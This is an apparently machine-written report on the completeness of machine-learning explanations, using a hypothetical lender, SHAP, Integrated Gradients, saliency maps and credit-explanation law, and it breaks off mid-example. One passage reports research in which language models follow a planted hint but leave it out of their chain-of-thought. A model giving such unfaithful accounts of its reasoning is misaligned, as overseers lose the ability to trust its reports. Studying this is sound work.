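# Completeness of explanations: judging whether an explanation shows which variables a model uses and how

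## What a complete explanation of a model has to convey

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of how a model arrives at its outputs. People ask for one when they need to check a decision, contest it or find the fault behind it. An explanation is complete to the degree that it conveys which variables the model uses and the steps by which it turns them into an output. Many common explanations are incomplete even when every statement in them is true. For instance, every entry in a ranked list of important factors can be correct, yet the reader may still be unable to work out how the model reached any particular decision.

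### Models, variables and black boxes

A model is a rule or formula that takes in values and returns an output, such as a yes or no, a price, or the next word of a sentence. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) describes the usual setup. The training data pair facts about each case (a patient's age, gender and medical history) with a label (whether the patient had a stroke), and an algorithm searches for a function that predicts the label from the facts. Each variable the model receives is an input feature. The input features are pixels for an image model and words or pieces of words for a language model.

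A hypothetical lender's model receives three input features: the applicant's monthly income, the monthly repayment on the loan, and the number of payments the applicant has missed. The model approves the loan if income exceeds three times the repayment, unless the applicant has missed two or more payments. To reach a decision, it computes internal variables, which are quantities that don't appear on the application form, such as three times the repayment and whether income exceeds that figure.

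The lender's model has a handful of variables, but a neural network has a great many, because it passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new values from those in the layer before. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (*Explaining Explanations*, 2018) report that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Current language models are far larger.

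*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons people call a model a black box. Some models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Others are proprietary and may be quite simple, as Rudin suspects of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin points out that when a complicated model is public, "we at least know what variables it uses". Outsiders may not even be able to run test cases through a secret model.

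Researchers often find out what a model uses by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove a feature or an internal part, or replace its value, and observe how the output changes. The result can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a lender approves an applicant who earns 4,000 a month, would repay 500, and has missed no payments. If the income is set to zero, the lender refuses. If it is set to 3,000, the average among the lender's applicants, the lender still approves, so only the first test shows that income affects the decision. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had the same difficulty with GPT-2 small, an early language model. Setting an internal part to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on its usual average value, so they replaced it with its average over a reference set of sentences. This removes information that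 varies from sentence to sentence, such as which name the part carries, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it carries a name.

### The two-part criterion

The first half of the criterion concerns which variables the model uses. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which a feature can be relevant: it may be statistically associated with the outcome, add information that other variables lack, improve predictive performance, change the fitted prediction function, or have a causal effect in the world. The criterion is about the fitted function, so a model uses a variable if changing that variable can change the output. An applicant's postcode may track approvals closely because richer people live in some districts, but the invented lender's rule does not contain postcode and so does not use it. A complete explanation lists every variable the model uses, so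 the reader can also conclude that the model does not use any variable missing from the list.

The second half is what the model does with the variables: the direction of each one's effect, where the thresholds are, how one variable changes the effect of another, and the order in which the steps run. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) identify nearly the same two parts from research on users. They report that people understood a music recommender best when the explanations covered all the information the system had and how it used that information.

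The lending rule shows how much a correct explanation can leave out. In this example, there are eight applicants, one for each combination of income (2,000 or 4,000), repayment (500 or 1,000) and missed payments (none or two), and the lender approves three of them. A feature's importance can be scored by shuffling its values among the applicants, running the model again and counting how many decisions change. On average, shuffling missed payments changes three decisions, while shuffling either income or repayment changes one. Scaled to add up to one, the scores are 0.6 for missed payments and 0.2 each for income and repayment. These scores are correct, and so is the one-sentence summary that the lender tends to approve people with higher incomes and fewer missed payments.

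| Explanation | Variables it conveys | Steps it conveys | What the reader can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | All three | All | Every decision, and the change that would reverse it |
| Scores: missed payments 0.6, income 0.2, repayment 0.2 | All three | None | No decision |
| "The lender tends to approve people with higher incomes and fewer missed payments" | Two of three | Direction only | A guess, identical for applicants who differ only in repayment |

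Two new applicants, Ana and Ben, each earn 3,200 and have missed no payments. Ana's loan would cost 1,000 a month and Ben's 1,100. A reader who has the rule can multiply these costs by three, get 3,000 and 3,300, and conclude that the lender approves Ana and refuses Ben. The reader can also tell Ben that he would be approved if he earned more than 3,300 or asked for a loan that costs 1,066 a month or less. A reader who has only the trend sentence would make the same guess for both applicants and be wrong about one of them.

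The scores do worse, because they cover every variable but cannot distinguish a policy from its opposite. A second lender who reversed every decision the first makes would have the same three scores, since shuffling a column flips the same decisions in both cases. Clinical researchers face the same limit. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that feature importance in tree-based risk models does not show the direction of an effect, the value at which a feature starts to matter, or how variables interact.

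### Rudin's argument about missing detail

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow from the start, rather than black boxes with explanations. One reason is that an explanation may leave out so much detail that it makes no sense, even if the black box predicts correctly and the explanation approximates its predictions correctly.

In image recognition, a common form of explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over a picture to show which pixels mattered for the output. Gilpin and colleagues describe one way to make such a map, which is to cover part of the picture, run the network again, record how the output changes, and repeat across the whole image. This amounts to ablation applied to pixels. A quicker way is to compute directly how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

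Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky beside two saliency maps, one of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so someone who sees only the maps can't tell why a network would label the picture a dog rather than a musical instrument. Rudin writes that a saliency map "leaves out all information about how relevant information is being used". By the two-part criterion, the map roughly shows which variables the network uses, in pixels, but not how it uses them.

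Rudin attributes the resemblance to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges, which are the same in a picture whatever label one asks about. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. A reader who sees a dog's outline highlighted under the word "husky" gains confidence in both the map and the network, but the same outline could appear even if the network were wrong every time.

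One photograph shows that this can happen but not how often, and some methods produce maps that differ more between labels. *RISE* (2018) introduced a technique that produces a separate pixel map for each decision, and one of its examples exposed an image classifier that had mistaken a black sheep for a cow. This weakens the part of Rudin's example that depends on the maps looking alike. The other part still holds, because the *RISE* map locates the pixels that counted towards "cow" but doesn't show why they did. *RISE* suggests that the training data held few black sheep, but this is conjecture. Rudin and Carlson similarly concede that an explanation sometimes reveals that a network misclassified an object because it was relying on a completely different part of the image. A map can expose that error because it concerns which variables the network uses, but the map will look fine if the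 network uses the right region in the wrong way.

Rudin extends the complaint beyond images. An "explanation" most often means a second model that reproduces most of the black box's predictions and yields a pattern such as "people who have fallen behind on their credit are more likely to default". Like the trend sentence about the lender, this describes how predictions vary with the features. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends". These names fit because nobody would expect to recompute a loan decision from a summary statistic. The wording also matters legally, as Rudin notes that it is unclear whether European data-protection law requires an explanation of an automated decision to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

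Rudin proposes using models that serve as their own explanations. One example predicts arrest within two years under three rules: if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Like the lending rule, it meets both parts of the criterion. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. The case for replacing black boxes with such models is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as age and criminal record. Nobody has reduced a large language model to a few rules like these, so we still have to ask how much an explanation of one leaves out.

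### Completeness and faithfulness

Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument conflates faithfulness with completeness. An explanation is faithful if everything in it is true of the model. "The lender takes missed payments into account" is entirely faithful, but it is far from equal to the model. Only an explanation that is both faithful and complete would equal the model.

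Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, use the courtroom oath to distinguish soundness, their word for faithfulness, from completeness. Soundness is "nothing but the truth", and completeness is "the whole truth". They take both terms from formal logic, where a sound system proves only true statements and a complete one proves all of them. An explanation loses soundness when it describes a simpler model than the one in use, and completeness when it describes only part of the real model. Kulesza and colleagues' later paper gives an example of incompleteness in which a system with 10,000 features presents the ten most informative ones as if it used no others.

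The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) keeps this pair and divides completeness further. Output-completeness is how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. Reasoning-completeness, the sense that matches the two-part criterion, is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes. It is highest for models whose every operation is open to view and lowest for surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate the original's outputs regardless of how it produces them. According to the review, researchers often assess reasoning-completeness only qualitatively, by comparing one type of explanation with another.

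The lending example shows why a reader has to check an explanation for both completeness and faithfulness. The importance scores are faithful but leave out every step of the lender's procedure. Suppose a consultant instead reports that the lender approves anyone whose income minus repayment exceeds 1,200 and who has missed fewer than two payments. This report names the right variables, gives a definite procedure, and reproduces all eight of the original decisions, so it looks complete. But it is unfaithful, because the lender compares income with a multiple of the repayment and never subtracts. When Ben applies, the consultant's rule approves him and the lender does not.

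Researchers now dispute how this distinction applies to chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option and its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the test classes the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual result on three small open models, where at least 80% of the switches to the hinted option counted as unfaithful. They object that a short text has to leave out most of what a network computes, so reasoning that omits a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

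To tell the two apart, the researchers sampled 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 attempts for Google's Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside the suggested answer.

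The researchers' argument holds for part of the evidence. If a model leaves out a hint on one attempt but mentions it on another, the omission does look like selective reporting. But some hints never appeared, however many attempts were made, and by the researchers' own reasoning, leaving those out still counts as unfaithful. In either case, someone who receives a single piece of reasoning with the deciding factor missing does not know which variables the model used.

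### Other technical meanings of "completeness"

Researchers also use "completeness" for several narrower quantities. A method can score perfectly on one of these without showing both which variables a model uses and how it uses them. For example, a vendor could truthfully advertise "complete" importance scores that show none of the steps in the model's computation. In this report, "completeness" alone refers to the two-part criterion, and the other quantities have longer names.

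- The sum property, which the literature calls the "completeness axiom", requires importance scores to add up to the model's output minus a reference value; Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that no scoring method can combine it with three other properties: specificity, additivity and baseline invariance.
- The completeness of a circuit, a subset of a network's internal parts that researchers propose as the source of one behaviour, means for Wang and colleagues that the subset contains every part the network uses for the task.
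- *Completeness under selection*, a second sense for circuits in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), asks whether the chosen parts still do their job on prompts that played no role in choosing them.
- The concept completeness score measures how much of a model's accuracy one can recover from a given set of concepts alone.
- The completeness score of an attribution graph, a diagram of how patterns inside a network influence one another and the output on one prompt, measures how much of that influence comes from parts the analysis has identified and not from activity it failed to reproduce.
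- Completeness as generalisation, in Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, is how well an explanation of one case carries over to similar cases.
- The completeness of a chain-of-thought, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), is high when the model's answers barely change after researchers block its direct access to the question and leave it only the written reasoning.

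## Deciding how much detail an explanation must give

The two-part criterion sets no limit on length, so a developer can satisfy it for any neural network with an explanation that helps nobody. Gilpin and colleagues point out that revealing every parameter and mathematical operation always gives a perfectly complete explanation. ResNet performs ten billion operations to classify one picture. A reader who worked through them at one per second would need more than 300 years, and would probably still not know what in the picture had led to the classification. Anyone judging an explanation therefore first has to settle who will use it, what question it answers, and how much detail that use requires.

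### The trade-off between completeness and intelligibility

Gilpin and colleagues call a description interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses words that are meaningful to them. They call it more complete when it lets the person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Their definition of completeness also requires accuracy, so it partly covers faithfulness. Interpretability and completeness conflict because the most accurate descriptions are hard to read, while those that are easiest to read often give people little help in predicting what the system will do.

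They propose treating the conflict as a curve that runs from the most intelligible description to the most complete. They argue that a system should offer detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, even if the detailed ones are harder to follow, and that researchers should judge an explanation method by how it performs along the whole curve.

The value of extra detail varies along that curve. A loan applicant who moves from the trend sentence about the invented lender to the lender's actual rule can tell Ana's case from Ben's. Moving from the rule to the software that runs it wouldn't help the applicant predict any more decisions. But an engineer looking for a rounding error would need the software and could do little with the rule.

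Gilpin and colleagues also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations users can't understand, and worse to design the description to hide undesirable features of the system. People tend to prefer simpler descriptions, so a developer who relies on user ratings may end up with explanations that are persuasive rather than informative.

### Which details an explanation can leave out

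Rudin holds that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere. Philosophers who defend idealised explanations reply that leaving things out, or even distorting them, can help people understand. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another when they explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure. Real molecules do attract one another, but this simplification makes the link between temperature and pressure much easier to understand than a true account of every molecule would.

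This reply works for gases because physicists know roughly where the idealisation becomes inaccurate. Readers of a simplified account of a credit model usually don't know that, and can't find out without access to the model. An idealisation also makes the account less faithful, whereas an omission only makes it less complete.

Philosophers who study mechanisms, such as the workings of a cell or a clock, have argued over whether leaving out details makes an explanation worse. Critics accused these philosophers of believing that a model of a mechanism is complete only when it describes everything, so that adding details always improves it. Defenders answered that completeness concerns only relevant details, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and what might have happened instead. Adding relevant details still improves an explanation. A shorter account may be easier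 to teach or use, but that doesn't make it a better explanation.

For example, suppose Ben asks why the lender refused him when it approved Ana. Both earn 3,200, so the complete answer is that the lender compares income with three times the repayment, and that Ben's repayment is 100 higher than Ana's. The rule about missed payments is irrelevant because neither of them has missed one. Ana's brother has the same income as Ana and wants the same loan, but he has missed two payments. If he asks why the lender refused him when it approved her, a complete answer need only mention the missed payments.

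The norm of relevant detail is the most useful of these positions for someone judging an explanation, because it gives a reason for each omission that a critic can check. It has two weaknesses. First, deciding what is safe to leave out requires knowing what makes a difference, and for a neural network that takes experiments such as ablation. Second, a conveniently chosen contrast can hide a variable. For example, a lender whose model used postcodes could explain every refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved one from the same district, without ever mentioning postcode.

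Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of networks, set a stricter standard. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to explain every step in a continuous causal chain from input to output. It must also describe things that really exist in the network and be open to refutation. They accept that idealised explanations can supply useful rules of thumb, but exclude them from the field because such rules may have little support in what the network does.

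They also define how closely an explanation fits a model. For inputs from a stated set, the researcher compares the value the explanation gives at each intermediate stage with the value the model computes at the matching layer. The closer the values, the more faithful the explanation. Matching the final output is not enough. In the lending example, the consultant's rule approves Ana, as the lender does, but at an intermediate stage it computes 2,200 (her income minus her repayment) where the lender computes 3,000 (three times her repayment).

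An explanation can have no gaps without listing every multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Published weights give researchers the full implementation, but researchers still lack the algorithm in enough detail that someone could write it as a program and run it. ResNet's published weights are so unhelpful because they are complete only at the level of implementation, which few people ask about.

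Even at the level of the algorithm, the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also specify how to measure precision. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system requires a very precise explanation, but a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Their standard also covers only the network itself. A product that lets a language model call other software, or combines several models, can behave in ways that a perfect account of one network would not explain.

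### How extra detail affects readers

These arguments depend on readers being able to use the detail they receive. Many designers doubt this and keep explanations to a sentence. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested whether readers can use more detail by varying soundness (their word for faithfulness) and completeness separately. They built a music recommender from the listening records of about 200,000 people and gave 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, up to eight recommended songs each. Participants received explanations of the recommendations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked them why the system had chosen it.

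The researchers lowered completeness by removing kinds of information. The most complete version included a flowchart of the whole process, the system's confidence in each song, and all 15 listeners whose tastes it had matched to the participant's. The least complete version omitted the flowchart and confidence figures and showed only five of the listeners. The researchers lowered soundness by describing a simpler model than the real one. The recommender chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no tests. The most faithful version showed a sample of these trees, the middle version showed one tree fitted to imitate them, and the least faithful version showed a single test on one feature.

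| Version | Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Middle | Medium | Medium | Most participants near the bottom |
| Faithful but partial | High | Low | Among the worst scores |
| Simplified but broad | Low | High | Second-best average score, least trust |

The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements a participant made about the recommender from the number of correct ones, then rescaling the result to run from 0 to 10. They had expected the full version to overwhelm people and the middle version to work best, but found the opposite. Participants with the two most complete versions named more of the features the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). They also thought the explanations were more worth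 the effort.

Greater soundness caused problems when the explanation was not also complete. People who received the detailed sheets of decision trees voiced more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others. Those who also had a flowchart looked at it about half as often as people with the simplified sheets did. So a faithful account of one step can draw attention away from the whole process.

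The experiment is weak evidence for a general rule because each version had only four or five readers, the study was qualitative, and the participants had set aside up to two hours for it, which few loan applicants would do. However, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its input features. Participants also gave nearly the same ratings for soundness and for completeness, whichever version they had read. Readers' impressions of whether an explanation is complete are therefore a poor test of whether it is.

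The way an explanation presents detail also affects whether people can use it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports a user study of explanations of a system's training data. Participants who could open further detail step by step took in much more than those who had only a summary, and reported similar mental effort. Participants who received all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who read the summary. People were comfortable with the summaries even though the summaries were not adequate. These results favour the curve that Gilpin and colleagues describe, provided readers control how they move along it.

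### What the law requires

Where the law entitles people to an explanation, it fixes some of these choices. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

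An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a demanding minimum. Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to the woman being scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, it would also have to list scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers. For a scoring formula, this comes close to the full two-part criterion.

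The EU judges did not adopt the list. They held that European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data when a decision is fully automated and significantly affects them. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. But a company must still explain its system, however complex it is. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them, which is very close to the two-part criterion. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

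The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Ben would then be told that he would have been approved with an income above 3,300. This is true and useful, but it doesn't reveal the lender's rule, because a lender that required income to exceed the repayment by more than 2,200 would give him the same figure. If he then applied for a smaller loan costing 1,050 a month, the real lender would approve him and the other would not. An explanation can therefore meet the suggested legal standard and still leave out what its reader needs to know for the next application.

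American law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an application must state specific principal reasons. A contributor to the bankers' forum BankersOnline quotes wording under which it is insufficient to cite internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB, the federal agency that issues the regulation, adds in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. It does not require a particular number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

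Under the commentary, creditors also don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. In the CFPB's example, a creditor may write only "length of residence". Under the two-part criterion, such a notice gives some of the variables and none of the steps. It must be faithful but need not be complete, so an applicant can't conclude that a factor missing from the notice played no part.

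Two recent changes have left this duty in place. The agency had addressed opaque models directly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the agency's position that creditors can't excuse non-compliance by saying their technology is too complicated to understand. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, which removed the guidance but not the regulation. The agency then amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes: the end of provisions supporting liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on certain for-profit credit programmes. None of them concerns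 the statement of reasons.

### Writing down the claim before testing it

Once the user and the question are clear, the explainer should write down exactly what the explanation claims, because a vague claim can pass almost any test. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how easily importance scores mislead when nobody does this. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the credit for helping it predict "noir" goes to the French words it has just written, but if one asks which English word accounts for "noir", the answer is "black". Both sets of scores are correct answers to different questions.

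Nguyen measured the effect on a small open model that answered 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own words, 25% to the user's question, and most of the rest to formatting tokens. Nguyen then held the model's own words fixed, so that they still influenced the prediction but could receive no credit. This also changed how the prompt tokens ranked, and on average only 56% of the top five stayed in the top five. Someone who used the original scores to judge what mattered in the prompt would have been wrong about much of it.

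The remedy is a written statement that Nguyen calls an Attribution Contract. It specifies five things: the number being explained (such as a probability), what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates the output, and the features that can receive credit. The choice of number affects the explanation. A token's probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, yet they produced rankings of the prompt that had a correlation of only 0.47. A fair test then changes only the eligible features and measures the change in the chosen number. The contract doesn't determine which question to ask, and Nguyen's figures may not carry over to long texts because they come from short answers and a single scoring method.

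Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a longer checklist for studies that report importance scores. Its ten items cover the question (the model and output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline), the method (including how it treats absent features and how much sampling error it allows), and the evidence (test results and the known ways the method can fail). They do not present it as an agreed standard.

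The checklist's worked example is a credit model that estimates the probability of default from 14 columns of data, with 1,000 records from the training data as the baseline. The report has to disclose that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated, at 0.71, and that the chosen method therefore understates their joint effect. A reader who knows this won't take a low score for income as proof that income hardly matters. However, a report could complete all ten entries correctly without describing any step of the model's computation. The checklist clarifies what the scores mean, but completeness has to be judged separately.

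Both proposals are about importance scores, but the same entries work for any explanation if we add the range of inputs it covers and the detail its user needs. The two claims below use this form. One is about the hypothetical lender, and the other is about a language model that put a made-up fact in its summary of a document.

| Entry | Lender | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Approval or refusal | The probability of the first invented word |
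| Eligible features | Income and repayment | Words in the source document |
| What stays fixed | No missed payments | The part of the summary already written |
| Range of inputs | Incomes from 2,000 to 4,000, repayments from 500 to 1,100 | This document only |
| Detail needed | The exact rule, so that an applicant can recompute a decision | The passages that mattered, so that an editor can check them |

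Whether an explanation passes can depend on the range of inputs it claims to cover. If the consultant claims to explain only the lender's original eight decisions, comparing outputs will reveal no errors in the subtraction rule. If the claim covers the range in the table, Ben's application is enough to refute the rule. A consultant who could set the range after seeing the results could make the rule pass by leaving Ben out.

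## What importance scores leave out

Defining importance scores precisely doesn't restore the information lost in calculating them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common calculations, take the difference between the model's output for one case and its output for a baseline, and divide it among the input features.

### How SHAP computes a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In SHAP, the participants are the input features.

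The invented lender approves Ana, who earns 3,200, would repay 1,000 a month and has missed no payments. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The baseline is the lender's eight original applicants. The lender approves three of them, so the average output is 0.375. If all eight had Ana's income but kept their other details, the lender would approve four, raising the average by 0.125 to 0.5. If they also had Ana's repayment, the average would stay at 0.5. If they had her clean payment record too, the lender would approve all eight, adding the remaining 0.5.

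The result depends on the order of these replacements. If income comes last, it adds 0.5 instead of 0.125. SHAP therefore averages each feature's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of replacement | Income | Repayment | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, repayment, missed payments | +0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Income, missed payments, repayment | +0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Repayment, income, missed payments | +0.25 | −0.125 | +0.5 |
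| Repayment, missed payments, income | +0.5 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Missed payments, income, repayment | +0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Missed payments, repayment, income | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.375 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +0.29 | −0.08 | +0.42 |

For a model with d features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S take the values of the case in question and the others take baseline values. The score of feature i is then

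φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Every row of Ana's table adds up to 0.625, because each order leads from the same average to the same decision. The scores must therefore also add up to 0.625. This is the sum property:

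Σ φᵢ = f(x) − v(∅)

Here f(x) is the output for the case and v(∅) is the average output over the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and other researchers call it efficiency or conservation. The property makes the scores easy to present. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. SHAP might divide the difference of five percentage points into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

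Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive method combines this property with two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, though some people cite this uniqueness as a reason to trust the scores.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common versions. The interventional version, used for Ana, replaces features while ignoring how they vary together. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known feature values, and the single-reference version uses one baseline case. The interventional and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

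The most widely used SHAP software uses the interventional version because it is easier to estimate, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). This version runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Günther and colleagues construct a case with two features that are always equal in the data. Changing the model's output only where the two features differ can change the SHAP scores without affecting any real prediction.

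### How Integrated Gradients computes a score

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in too many ways to average over them all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that needs less computation. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly.

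The gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Suppose a model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than it was at a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by following a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collecting the gradients along the way:

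IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the user chooses a baseline (often a black image), computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line, averages the results, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature moves. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The sum property always holds for differentiable models, since adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

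Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients scores it 1 and the other 0. The Shapley calculation gives each a half, because whichever number changes second produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They had argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave corrected versions of the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

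Explanations of the same prediction often disagree on real tasks too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six scoring methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

One of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same scores, even if they work differently inside. SHAP also meets this requirement because it uses only outputs. The requirement is reasonable for dividing credit, but it means that the scores can't show a model's internal steps. A lender who divides income by three and compares the result with the repayment would make the same decisions as the lender who multiplies the repayment by three, so both would get the same scores. At most, such scores could show how outputs depend on inputs, and they omit much of that too.

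### Equal scores for different functions

In many corridors, a switch at each end controls the same lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A model of the lamp takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A second model returns 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, so changing either input from 0 to 1 lowers the output by a half. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline gives equal weight to all four combinations of input values.

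| | Exactly one input is 1 | 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output over the baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average with x₁ fixed at 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average with x₂ fixed at 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP score of x₁ | ½(0) + ½(−1/2) = −1/4 | ½(−1/4) + ½(−1/4) = −1/4 |
| SHAP score of x₂ | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Output after changing x₁ to 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output after changing both to 0 | 0 | 1 |

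A reader who has the output and the scores can't tell these models apart. But getting an output of 1 requires changing one input in the lamp model and both inputs in the additive model, so the change that works for one model fails on the other.

The scores leave out information because there are fewer of them than facts to convey. Günther and colleagues point out that once the reader knows the output, SHAP supplies d equations, one for each feature. There are 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns, the averages v(S). With two features, the reader has two equations for three unknowns. The reader can work out the baseline average and the difference between the two middle averages in the table, but not the value of either middle average. For a credit model with 14 columns, like the one in Sarpong and Commey's checklist, the reader would have 14 scores for 16,383 unknown averages.

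### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Importance scores can even give the wrong list of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small decision tree with two binary features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), where feature 1 alone determines the output.

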